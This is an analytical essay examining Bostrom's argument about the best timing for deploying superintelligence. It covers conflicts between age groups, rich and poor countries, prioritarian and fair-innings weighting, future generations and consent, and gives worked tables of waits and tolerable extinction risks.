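The first row is 0% because Bostrom assumes that the death rate after deployment is that of healthy people in their early twenties. A successful deployment would therefore not reduce their chance of dying this year. They lose nothing by waiting until their death rates begin to climb, provided that safety keeps improving.

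The conflict between age groups is therefore sharper than the constant rate implied. If the risk starts at 50%, the best deployment date is 2.3 years away for a person with nine years left and 19 years away for a person with 40. With the earlier date, the older person can expect 737 more years and the younger person 849. With the later date, the younger person can expect about 1,224 years and the older person 91, because she has only a 6% chance of living to see deployment. Choosing the later date lowers her life expectancy by about 650 years and raises his by about 375.

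At this starting risk, a planner who adds up everyone's years would wait 14.8 years. A vote among purely self-interested people would probably produce a later date. Half the world's population is younger than about 31, and most of that half have at least 40 years left, so the median voter would want to wait around 19 years. The planner chooses an earlier date because a minority with high death rates would lose so much from a longer wait, and a vote doesn't reflect the size of people's losses.

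Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks that unanimous agreement would be too much to ask, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. On the figures above, developers could not win that support by appealing to self-interest alone. With safety improving by 10% a year, a majority would be better off refusing immediate deployment at any risk above about 1%. At risks that low, they would gain only a little by waiting, so people who had other reasons to dislike the delay might still agree to immediate deployment.

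### Rich and poor countries

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries do not have more years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their youth does not give them a reason to prefer a later date. He notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap narrows considerably when he compares the average years left to people already alive, but he says it does not close. He cites two papers on the demography of remaining lifetimes and gives no figures for any country.

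The claim is doubtful. Recent United Nations estimates put life expectancy at birth at about 85 in Japan and 54 in Nigeria, and median age at about 49 and 18. Bostrom's own shortcut, subtracting median age from life expectancy, gives 36 remaining years in both countries. But it understates the Nigerian figure more than the Japanese one, because many more Nigerians die in early childhood and those who reach 18 can expect to live well past 54. Two countries are not enough to establish the worldwide average, but for this pair the gap appears to have reversed, with the typical Nigerian having more years left.

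Even a real gap of a few years in remaining life would make little difference to the recommended wait. Under the constant-rate rule, the wait from a 50% start is 9.0 years for a population with 38 years left and 9.8 years for one with 42.

Current death rates are a better guide to who loses from a delay, but they are not consistently higher in poorer countries. A larger share of the population dies each year in Japan than in many poorer countries because so many Japanese are old. At any given age, though, a poor person is usually more likely to die within the year than a rich one. Among people of the same age, the poor therefore usually gain more from an earlier date, but a poor country as a whole may gain more or less than a rich one.

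### Who would get treatment

The model gives everyone 1,400 years after a successful deployment. A commenter on Bostrom's paper asked why, and listed several obstacles, including national exclusion, elite capture of the technology and slow spread. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400, the commenter pointed out, average life expectancy would hardly move from 40 years. (It would rise to about 40.0005, ten times the increase that the commenter gave, and the tolerable risk would be about 1 in 80,000.)

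The table covers less extreme cases. It assumes that everyone without access keeps an ordinary lifespan of 40 years, and it returns to the constant death rate so that the results can be compared with the earlier tables.

| Share of people treated | Average years left after success | Tolerable risk, now or never | Wait from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 720 | 94% | 9.6 years |
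| 10% | 176 | 77% | 11.5 years |
| 1% | 54 | 25% | 22.1 years |

Even if only one person in ten gets treatment, deployment raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 77%. This threshold also applies to each person's own interest if nobody knows beforehand who will benefit, because everyone then has a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life. If the beneficiaries are already obvious from their wealth or nationality, the other nine in ten face the same danger for no extra years, so they should accept no risk unless deployment improves their lives in other ways.

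Bostrom agrees that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he treats such questions as outside his paper's scope. One reason for optimism is that a superintelligence might make treatment very cheap. A commenter on the paper, discussing how the powerful would behave, described rich people who would help if it cost almost nothing, but not if it made "a dent in the yacht and caviar budget". If that is roughly right, the share of people treated will depend mostly on what the treatment costs to produce, which nobody can estimate yet.

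### How soon treatment would arrive

The model also assumes that death rates fall on the day of deployment, although Bostrom expects trials and slow distribution to delay any medical breakthrough that comes before then. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom added that it would be hard for expensive longevity treatments to have a global effect. A superintelligence might speed up trials and manufacturing, but some of these obstacles would surely remain.

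For most people, a lag makes little difference. If treatment arrives ten years after deployment, the threshold for someone with nine years left falls only from 51% to 50% under the constant-rate rule. She has about a one-in-three chance of surviving the lag, and that chance of gaining 1,400 years is still very valuable.

A long lag before treatment affects the very ill differently, because most of them would die before treatment reached them. For someone with one year left, the threshold is 90% whether treatment is immediate or comes after two years, but it falls to 82% with a five-year lag and 5% with a ten-year lag. Their tolerable risk in the now-or-never comparison drops from 99.9% to 6% with a ten-year lag. Dying patients therefore have the strongest interest in early deployment only if treatment follows within a few years. Doctors sometimes give experimental drugs to such patients before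 approval, which could shorten the lag for some of them.

### What people say they want

If people followed the model, support for faster AI would rise with age and illness and, more weakly, with poverty. Neither Bostrom nor his critics cite a survey that tests this. Haggstrom guesses that the average person, asked what chance of extinction in 2030 would be worth accepting for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is plausible, but it is a guess about people in general and gives no reason to expect the old to answer differently from the young. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper thought that only a scattered minority would eagerly accept a lifespan of 200 or 1,000 years, since no society treats extreme longevity as a priority.

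Bostrom expects people's stated views to differ from the model's predictions. Groups may hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards. People may also care about their relatives or later generations, misjudge their own interests, or adjust their answers to sound respectable. Some want AI sooner for other reasons, such as profit or glory. A useful survey would therefore have to give everyone the same probability of catastrophe and the same promised benefit before asking for a preferred date. Otherwise, researchers who found that pensioners distrust AI would learn little about how pensioners weigh their remaining years.

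The nearest evidence on health comes from *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (Tsevat et al., 1998). As Bostrom reports, the study asked patients how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health, and more than two thirds would give up at most a month. People who made decisions for the patients underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients would give up even less.

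Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value staying alive, but the study also weakens one of his reasons why the sick should want an early date. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health rates her present health at 11/12 of excellent or better, so restoring it would make her life at most 1.09 times as good. A quality ratio of 2 or 10 would have to come from something other than health. Her high death rate is still a reason to want deployment soon, but an outsider who sets the quality weights for her is likely to underestimate how much she has to lose.

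Policymakers' ages may also affect policy. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a forum post about the paper, describes Western politics as "something of a gerontocracy" that will have an extra incentive to rush. The model also favors earlier deployment for older leaders, but the effect is modest. A leader with 15 years left to live, facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, would do best to wait about six years. That is much sooner than the 19 years that would suit someone with 40 years left, but it still favors waiting over deploying at once.

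## Deciding whether the worse off get extra weight

A planner who adds up everyone's years already favours the old to some extent, because they lose so much by waiting. Many people think the planner should also follow prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this would bring the best deployment date forward, since the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an early date. Whether he is right depends largely on whether being old counts as badly off, and a long-running argument in health policy suggests that it doesn't.

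### Welfare and weight

A utilitarian planner ranks policies by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ. A prioritarian planner puts each person's welfare through a function g first, and ranks policies by

g(V₁) + g(V₂) + … + g(Vₙ).

In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, Adler requires g to be strictly increasing and strictly concave, so that extra welfare always adds value but adds less the more welfare a person already has. If g is the logarithm, an extra year for someone who would otherwise live 40 years counts about twice as much as an equally good year for someone who would otherwise live 80.

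Giving the worse off extra weight is easy to confuse with diminishing marginal utility. Bostrom separates the two with the example of a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person usually benefits more from it than a rich person, and a utilitarian planner would give it to her for that reason alone. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash, needs a taxi home and would benefit as much as the poor person. The utilitarian is now indifferent, while the prioritarian still gives the money to the poor person because her life is worse overall.

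The same distinction applies to years of life. Curvature over years describes how much a person values her own later years, and researchers can look for evidence of it in her choices. Her choices about her own life can't reveal the shape of g, because that is a moral judgement about the claims of different people. A model can include both, but a survey is poor evidence for g unless it separates them. People who would rather give ten years to a child than to a pensioner may think the child has a stronger claim, or may just think the child would enjoy them more.

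### Four measures of bad luck

Bostrom considers four ways in which the length of a life might make someone badly off.

The first measure of being worse off is having few years left to live. Being about to fall ill and die seems unfortunate, so this measure gives old people more weight and favours an earlier deployment date.

The second measure of being badly off is having lived few years so far. This gives the young more weight, which favours a later date, though other badly-off groups' interests may still favour an earlier one. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years.

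Bostrom prefers a third measure, total lifespan, which treats these two patients equally. He extrapolates recent gains in life expectancy to work out who has the shorter total in rich countries. Children have long expected lifespans because they will benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. He estimates that the expected total is lowest for people around age 80. Since far more people are well below 80 than well above it, he concludes that the young are better off on the whole and that this measure also favours an earlier date. He leaves the question open for poor countries, where high infant mortality complicates the pattern.

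The low point probably comes at a younger age than that. In a rich country at present death rates, someone aged 80 can expect to reach about 89, someone aged 60 about 84 and someone aged 20 about 80. Medical progress would have to add nine years to the 20-year-old's life before it exceeded the 80-year-old's, and the 60-year-old has much less time to benefit from such progress. These totals differ by only about a tenth, so weights based on them would be nearly equal. Bostrom's argument is stronger if a breakthrough in life extension is coming without AI. People who would die shortly before the breakthrough would have far shorter lives than everyone else, and giving them priority would favour earlier deployment.

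The fourth measure, which Bostrom calls the full cup, treats a life as complete at about seventy, so dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little. This favours deploying much later, because it removes most of the value of long lifespans, while a failed deployment could still deprive young people of years before seventy. The old have little at stake either way because their lives already count as complete.

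With the rising death rates from the previous section, a 20-year-old can expect to live 47.6 of the 50 years before she turns 70. An immediate successful deployment would raise that to 49.1. If years after 70 count for nothing and life is no better after deployment, she should accept a risk of only about 3% in the now-or-never comparison, instead of 96%. If life after deployment is twice as good, the figure is 52%.

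Bostrom replies that the full-cup view rests on confusing age with the things that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities. A successful deployment would restore people's health and let them look forward to a long future with friends and family who could expect the same, so there would be no reason for years to stop being valuable at seventy. This is a convincing argument about what the years would be worth to the person living them, but it doesn't settle whether someone who has already had eighty years has as strong a claim to more as someone who has had twenty.

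### Fair innings

The fair innings argument addresses that question. In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) contrasts it with what he calls the anti-ageist argument, which he has a good deal of sympathy for. The anti-ageist argument holds that everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of her life, however long it turns out to be. Someone with six months left therefore suffers the same injustice as anyone else if her life is cut short, and a rescuer who passes her over because she is ill adds a second misfortune to her illness.

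But it also seems unfair for someone who has had a long and happy life to take the last hospital bed from someone who hasn't. According to the fair innings argument, everyone should have an equal chance to reach a reasonable age, say seventy. Years after that are a bonus, which society may withdraw when necessary to help others reach that age.

Harris sees a difficulty with the fair-innings threshold. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old for dialysis could argue that 40 years is a fair innings, and the same argument would always favour the younger patient. A defender of the threshold might compare life to running a mile. If an average person needs seven minutes, a runner given four minutes has no fairer a chance than one given three. Harris finds this only partly persuasive, because people value the distance they cover as well as finishing. He settles for a vague threshold that separates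 the old from everyone else, and would use it only when it is impossible to save everyone who wants to live.

The economist Alan Williams made the idea more quantitative. In the version in *Intergenerational Equity* (Williams, 1997), the aim is to reduce inequality in people's health over their whole lifetimes, including its quality. He concluded that this requires favouring the young over the old by more than efficiency alone would justify.

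*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) shows that a preference for the young follows from prioritarianism itself. It uses the philosopher Greg Bognar's case of a doctor with one dose of a drug that would give ten healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two patients. For a prioritarian whose g is the logarithm of years lived, extending a life from 20 years to 30 adds log(30/20), or 0.41, and extending one from 70 to 80 adds log(80/70), or 0.13, so the younger patient's claim is about three times as strong.

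Their general result concerns two people who have the same income and chance of survival at each age but are now at different ages. If reducing the younger person's risk of death adds at least as much expected welfare as the same reduction for the older person, a prioritarian with any strictly concave g must strictly prefer to help the younger one. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which values lives by what people would pay to reduce their own risks, can favour the older person even when she gains less.

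This result is a serious problem for Bostrom's claim about the old. In ordinary medicine, the young usually have more years to gain, so a utilitarian favours them. A successful deployment removes this difference by offering everyone the same 1,400 years. People would still differ in how much life they have had if deployment fails, as in Bognar's case. Bostrom's example of the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old doesn't test this, because both would die at 30 without the therapy, whereas a failed deployment would end one person's life at 20 and another's at 80.

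### An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old

Suppose the planner has to choose a deployment date for two people. One is 80 and has nine years left without AI, and the other is 20 and has 60 years left. The starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, death rates rise with age, and there is no discounting or change in quality of life. The older person would want to wait 2.3 years and the younger one 29 years.

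The table shows the best date for the two people together. In the second, third and fourth rows, each person's weight is inversely proportional to the measure named. The last row applies a fair innings of 70 strictly, so the older person's extra years count for nothing when they conflict with the younger person's interests.

| Weighting | Weight on the 80-year-old (20-year-old = 1) | Best wait | 80-year-old's expected years | 20-year-old's expected years |
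|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 6.2 years | 652 | 1,040 |
| Years left | 6.7 | 2.9 years | 735 | 886 |
| Total years | 0.9 | 6.6 years | 636 | 1,055 |
| Years already had | 0.25 | 29 years | 10 | 1,348 |
| Fair innings of 70 | 0 | 29 years | 10 | 1,348 |

Bostrom's preferred measure, total years, makes the date slightly later. Only the weights based on years left support his conclusion for this pair.

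As the older person's weight falls, the planner's chosen date moves gradually later, to about 12 years, and then jumps to 28 when the weight reaches about 0.39. She has only a 30% chance of still being alive at year 12, so each further year of delay does her less expected harm than the one before. Below a weight of about 0.39, the planner does better to choose a date that suits the younger person, even though the older person will probably have died by then. A moderate disagreement about how much priority to give the worse off can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about when to deploy.

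The last row also depends on keeping the threshold at 70. Bostrom notes in a footnote that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to match. If the right comparison is with people who live to 1,400 after deployment, someone who dies at 80 just before it has missed out almost as badly as someone who dies at 20. On the analogy with the mile, neither has had nearly enough time, so their claims would be equal and the best wait would return to 6.2 years. That inference seems too quick, because someone who dies at 80 has at least had a career and perhaps a family, even if she misses the next thousand years.

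Fixed weights are also a simplification, because the choice of date changes how long each person can expect to live. Adler and colleagues describe two full versions of prioritarianism under risk. The ex ante version applies g to each person's expected lifetime welfare, so it gives priority to people with poor prospects. The ex post version applies g to the welfare of each lifetime a person might have and then takes the average, so it gives priority to people whose lives turn out badly.

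For this pair, if g is the logarithm, the ex ante version shortens the wait from 6.2 years to 5.3, and the ex post version lengthens it to 8.3. With a more strongly curved g, in which a year's weight falls with the square of lifetime welfare, the ex ante wait is under five years and the ex post wait is 29. Adler and colleagues use both degrees of curvature in their simulations.

The ex ante version favours the older person because her lower chance of surviving until deployment gives her the lower expected lifetime. The ex post version gives most weight to the shortest life that could result, that of a 20-year-old killed in a failed deployment. The general result about favouring the young is compatible with this difference, since it compares small reductions in present risk for people who otherwise have the same prospects at each age. Bostrom's conclusion about the old can therefore hold if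 fairness concerns people's chances, but not if it concerns how their lives actually go.

Neither version is clearly right. An ex post planner can reject a gamble that everyone affected would accept. Suppose everyone were 33 and counted all their years equally. Each person would accept a 97% risk of death for the chance of a 1,400-year life, but an ex post planner using the logarithm would accept no more than 79%. An ex ante planner would follow their unanimous choice, but can choose one policy even though another offers a better distribution of possible outcomes by the planner's own ranking, which violates what Adler and colleagues call stochastic dominance.

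### Priority for the poor

Bostrom's argument looks easier to defend when applied to the poor, since few people would deny that they are badly off. Adler and colleagues simulated the value of reducing risks of death for Americans at different incomes. With a logarithmic g, income made almost no difference, because the rich had more welfare to lose by dying, which roughly cancelled the extra weight on the poor. With the more strongly curved g, reducing risks for the poor was the most valuable.

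A successful deployment would favour the poor more than this, provided they shared in the benefits. It would bring rich and poor closer to the same standard of living, so the poor would gain more, and their gains would also get more weight.

Giving the poor more weight could make the best deployment date earlier or later. A poor 20-year-old with 60 years left has an interest in waiting, and a prioritarian planner gives that interest more weight too. Many of the world's poorest people are very young, and Bostrom's claim that the poor still have fewer years left on average is doubtful. The net effect will be unclear until someone calculates it with actual life tables.

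### What very old patients want

Bostrom's other argument against the full cup is that old people themselves reject it. He cites *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), who interviewed 414 patients at four American academic medical centres. On average, the patients rated a year in their current state as equal to 9.7 months in excellent health, although only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good.

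Answers varied widely around the average. About 41% of patients would give up no time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, while 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health. A fifth of the people who made decisions for the patients underestimated the value a patient put on her current life by at least three months in twelve. Tsevat and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask very old patients directly.

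The patients weren't representative of the very old, because they had to be well enough to be interviewed and to understand the question, and the researchers excluded people in hospice care. These exclusions matter because many people rate severe dementia as worse than death (*States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*, 2016). Sicker patients also seem more willing to trade time for health. *Health values of the seriously ill* covered 1,438 patients from groups in which about half were expected to die within six months, and their average answer was equivalent to 8.8 months.

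Another problem is that the question only compares years after the age of 80 with each other, by setting a longer life in poor health against a shorter one in good health. A person who thought that all her years after seventy were worth a tenth of her earlier ones could still refuse to give up any of them for better health. The stronger evidence against the full cup is that patients unwilling to trade time were also more likely to want resuscitation and other life-extending treatment, which suggests that they didn't think the extra years were worthless.

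None of this counts against the fair innings argument. Harris already assumes that an old person may want to live just as much as a young one. He asks which of them should live when only one can, and the question is hard because both strongly want to.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

The commenter who objected that the now-or-never rule treats a 97% chance of extinction like the certain death of 97% of people made the same objection to the timing models. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best date to deploy comes when the risk is still 32%. The model would rate a deployment on that date just as highly if it were certain to kill 32% of people.

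If the victims are chosen by lottery, each person faces the same 97% chance of death as in the shared gamble, so the change doesn't help the critic or the defender much. The two cases come out equal under utilitarianism and both versions of prioritarianism, because each view adds up values calculated one person at a time, regardless of whether people die together or separately. Under ex ante prioritarianism, separate deaths would be worse than the shared gamble only if the victims were known in advance, since they would then have no chance of survival.

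Bostrom replied in the online discussion that a lottery gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, and that some egalitarians care about outcomes. In the shared gamble, everyone gets the same outcome, because either everyone lives or everyone dies.

A planner can account for this concern by finding, for each possible outcome, the equal lifespan for everyone that would be just as good, and then averaging across outcomes. Suppose everyone is 33 and will live to 73 without AI. In the shared gamble, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies at 33 and a 3% chance that everyone lives to 1,433, which averages to 75 years. In the lottery, 97% of people are certain to die at 33 and the rest live to 1,433. If the planner uses the logarithm to measure how bad inequality is, the lottery is only as good as everyone living to 37. This planner would narrowly prefer the shared gamble to the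 status quo and firmly reject the lottery, as Bostrom suggests.

But the same planner would approve of killing 75% of people for certain, because the equivalent lifespan would then be about 85 years. Most people would find that nearly as monstrous as killing 97%, so inequality can't be all that is wrong with the lottery. Much of the rest is surely that someone kills people without their consent for the benefit of others.

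Bostrom made the related point that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the numbers are the same. He has a point, since a developer who deploys a dangerous system isn't trying to kill anyone. But deployment is still a human act, and calling it progress doesn't mean the people it might kill have consented. The commenter also thought the shared gamble was worse than the lottery, because the lottery's survivors could have descendants.

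## Deciding whether future generations count

Almost none of these calculations gives any weight to the survivors' descendants or anyone else not yet born. Counting them can move the best deployment date by decades. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself made one of the best-known arguments for counting them.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is about how a utilitarian who cares about everyone who might ever live should weigh faster technological progress against safety. Humanity might settle other galaxies, so each year of delay prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1% of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million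 years.

In the same paper, Bostrom noted that speed matters more to a utilitarian who counts only existing people, because some of them might live long enough to benefit from life extension. The 2026 paper's focus on living people develops this earlier point, though Haggstrom finds that focus "very uncharacteristic" of Bostrom.

Even a low discount rate makes the longest worthwhile delay far shorter than 10 million years. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of a good future from 99% to 100%, and that life in the meantime is worth little by comparison. With a discount rate of 3%, the delay is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about four months. At 0.5% the limit is two years, and at 0.1% it is ten years.

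A planner who does not discount later generations' welfare must still allow for the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait, which has the same effect as discounting. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a percentage point of safety is again worth about ten years of delay. If it is one in a million a year, the percentage point is worth 10,000 years. Bostrom's figure therefore holds only if the wait is almost perfectly safe. His ranking of safety above speed depends less on this assumption. By comparison, existing people, with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, would wait only five months for the same percentage point.

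In a 2013 paper, Bostrom put the expected value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at over a hundred times the value of a million human lives. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking that claim literally. He now says the same about the 2026 paper, which he thinks errs in the opposite direction.

### Reasons to count only the living

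Person-affecting views are attractive because, as the philosopher Thornley notes, declining to create someone who would have had a good life leaves no existing person worse off, all else being equal. A death, by contrast, is a loss to the person who dies.

Person-affecting views also avoid some extreme demands. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500 who can either save a child from malaria or raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 10^17 good lives, the second option adds ten expected lives, while the first saves one. Many people would still save the child. But Thornley argues that person-affecting views face similar demands in imaginary cases where one person splits into two, unless they lose much of what made them person-affecting.

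Bostrom defends the restriction modestly, treating it as only one element of a more complicated ethics. He points out that he had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective, which he says is even further from how governments behave.

One commenter on the paper went further than Bostrom, arguing that if more than 10^23 people might one day exist, giving each of them significant weight makes everyone now alive count for almost nothing. He called this a "ghastly moral stance" and said that a pause in AI development would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He admitted that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

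Another commenter objected that delaying a cure is a forgone benefit rather than a harm, since nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before discovering one. The first commenter replied that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The distinction doesn't change a sum of life years, but it matters to anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, because a failed deployment kills people while a delay leaves them to die of other causes. A ban that blocks a willing developer falls between the two but seems closer to letting die.

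### What people want for humanity

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, thinks the restriction misrepresents what living people care about. They care about the future of humanity, he says, so an analysis of their concerns should include it. He points out that climate policy covers decades and that plans for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years. In his view, governments neglect the distant future mainly because they can't predict it, but extinction is an exception because its long-term effect on a country is certain.

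Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for current citizens, and leave large debts to later generations. The commenter who favoured acceleration added that birth rates are falling and that emissions keep rising despite decades of debate.

This is decent evidence that voters give later generations less weight than themselves, but not that they give them no weight. Falling birth rates are especially weak evidence, since a couple who want one child instead of three may still be horrified by the thought of no more children being born anywhere. Habryka similarly says that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life.

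*Against person affecting views* (2009) uses a similar case, in which everyone is sterilized and life goes on without any later generations. Most people in the example are unhappy about this, and a person-affecting view can count their unhappiness as a loss. To test the view properly, we have to suppose that nobody minds. Anyone who still thinks the end of humanity would be bad must then reject the view.

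The commenter who favoured acceleration quoted a finding by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that people "do not find human extinction uniquely bad" when asked in the most straightforward way. In their 2019 study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that going from 80% killed to everyone killed was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% killed.

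The quotation leaves out the study's other versions of the question. Nearly half of participants thought the final step was the worse one when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, and about three quarters did when survival would lead to an extremely good future. The last version is closest to a choice about transformative AI, where success could bring a far better world. The study therefore supports Habryka more than it supports the commenter who cited it, although it doesn't show how much people would give up to prevent extinction.

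### Ancestors and newborns

Habryka also suggests applying the rule to earlier generations. He thinks that if they had followed it, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

A small calculation supports him. Someone with 40 years left who could gain another 1,360 should accept any technology whose chance of killing everyone is less than 34 times its chance of ending ageing. That includes a technology with a 1% chance of ending ageing, a 20% chance of causing extinction and a 79% chance of doing nothing. If each generation took this gamble until one ended ageing or died out, the chance of extinction would be about 95%.

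No earlier generation had such a technology, and a defender of the rule could say without contradiction that our ancestors would have been right to use it. But most people are probably glad that their ancestors had other priorities.

Counting only existing people also makes the choice of deployment date depend awkwardly on when they are counted. With realistic death rates, a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, a planner who counts only people alive today would deploy in 14.8 years. Nearly two billion people will have been born by then, and a failed deployment would kill them too. A planner who counts everyone alive on that date would want to wait about five more years, because the population will be younger and have a lower death rate.

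Restricting concern to people already born is also stricter than many person-affecting views. As Thornley explains, population ethicists usually pair the claim that we need not create happy people with the claim that we must not create people whose lives would be bad. A planner who ignores everyone not yet born ignores the second claim as well. If a badly aligned AI left the current generation comfortable and made every later generation miserable, the outcome would count as a success under Bostrom's formulas.

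### Giving up a tenth of life expectancy

The commenter who compared the now-or-never rule to killing 97% of people also tested how much Bostrom's dates depend on disregarding later generations completely. He supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. He found the date that maximises expected years of life, then delayed deployment until expected years had fallen by a tenth.

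The basic timing rule reproduces his main example. With a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best date for existing people is 8 months away and gives them about 1,121 expected years of life. If they accept 10% less, or 1,009 years, they can wait 10.9 years, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 18.6% to 6.4%. The commenter reports 11 years, and says that accepting the same 10% reduction raises every wait in Bostrom's main timing table to at least four years. If people give up half their life expectancy, every wait is at least 28 years.

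The result also holds with realistic death rates. The best wait for existing people is then 8.4 years. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy lengthens the wait to about 22 years and lowers the probability of catastrophe at deployment to 2%.

But the method requires the whole sacrifice no matter how little it reduces the risk. With a starting risk of 1%, people would wait 4.5 years and lose 139 expected years each to cut the risk by only 0.4 percentage points. In the main example, they lose 112 years for a cut of 12 points. If safety isn't improving at all, they still wait more than four years, which the commenter acknowledges is fruitless.

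A better test is to ask how much people value humanity's survival and let that determine the date. Suppose someone thinks it is worth F years of her own life, whether or not she is there to see it. The best date then maximises

E(t) + F × e^(−λt) × (1 − P(t)),

where E(t) is her own expected years, P(t) is the catastrophe probability at deployment and λ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The table uses a λ of 0.1%, a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year.

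| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Best wait | Catastrophe probability at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 140 | 1.4 years | 17% |
| 1,400 | 6.6 years | 10% |
| 14,000 | 21 years | 2.2% |
| Unlimited | 29 years | 0.9% |

The 11-year wait is best for someone who values humanity's survival as much as about 3,000 years of her own life, or roughly two 1,400-year lifespans. That is much more concern than "10%" suggests. Someone who valued humanity's survival at a tenth of her own lifespan would wait only nine months longer than a purely self-interested person. Bostrom's dates are sensitive to concern for later generations, as the commenter says, but the commenter's method understates how much concern it takes to shift them.

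For a planner, though, F could easily be large. The 10^17 future lives in Thornley's example amount to 12.5 million for every person now alive. If each lasts 70 years, and the planner gives each of those years a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a living person's year, F is 8,750 and the best wait is about 18 years.

The last row partly addresses the worry about rounding errors. The best wait levels off at 29 years however many people might one day exist, because other dangers also threaten them. The harm to people alive today is still severe. Their life expectancy falls from about 1,121 years to 690, and between a third and a half of them die before deployment, depending on which death rates the planner uses.

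### Children, parents and a world people understand

Many people care more about their own families than about humanity in general. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might want AI deployed later for her grandchildren's sake, but points out that grandchildren also love their grandparents and might want it deployed earlier. He thinks these concerns come to "roughly a wash".

When people care about each other equally, their concern doesn't change the best choice for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, because it multiplies each person's years by the same amount. For the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old from the previous section, who face a starting risk of 50%, the planner's best wait is 6.2 years whether or not the two care about each other.

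Their own preferences change a great deal, however. If each counts only their own years, the older person would wait 2.3 years and the younger one 29. If each gives the other's years half the weight of their own, they would wait 4.3 and 9.9 years. The younger person's preferred wait changes much more because her grandmother would almost certainly die during a 29-year wait, while she loses relatively little by deploying sooner. Young people would be the majority in a vote, so concern for relatives could bring deployment forward considerably.

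Older and younger people may not care about each other equally, since parents often give up more for their children than they get back. If the older person counts the younger one's years fully and the younger one counts the older one's at half weight, the planner's best wait rises from 6.2 years to 7.4. Bostrom also notes that the best date moves slightly later if a prioritarian gives the old extra weight, because the people the old care about are mostly younger. The analysis leaves out descendants not yet born. Haggstrom complains that it has no place for his own concern for future generations, even though he is an existing person.

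Jan Kulveit objects more broadly that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a sum of quality-adjusted years captures none of this. Bostrom replies that he did discuss children, that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

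His answer about understanding is reasonable, since most people already use devices they couldn't explain. His answer about the world ending is less convincing. Wanting humanity to continue is a preference living people can have, so a person-affecting view that includes preferences has to count it. Only a view that defines welfare as the length and pleasantness of people's lives can leave it out. A modeller could count only existing people and still include more than their life years, as the table above does if F stands for what living people want.

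### Consent

In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Haggstrom argues that developers need informed consent before they expose everyone to a risk of extinction. In his reply to Bostrom, he considers the argument that people are confused about what they really want, so early deployment would serve their true preferences. He calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects it when it means giving people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

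Bostrom's answer to Kulveit, that working out the trade-offs doesn't settle who decides, applies here too. He expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the practical question is how people with some influence should use that influence.

The separation is sound, but it means that the tolerable risks in Bostrom's tables are at most risks that certain people would have reason to accept if asked, not risks that a developer may impose.

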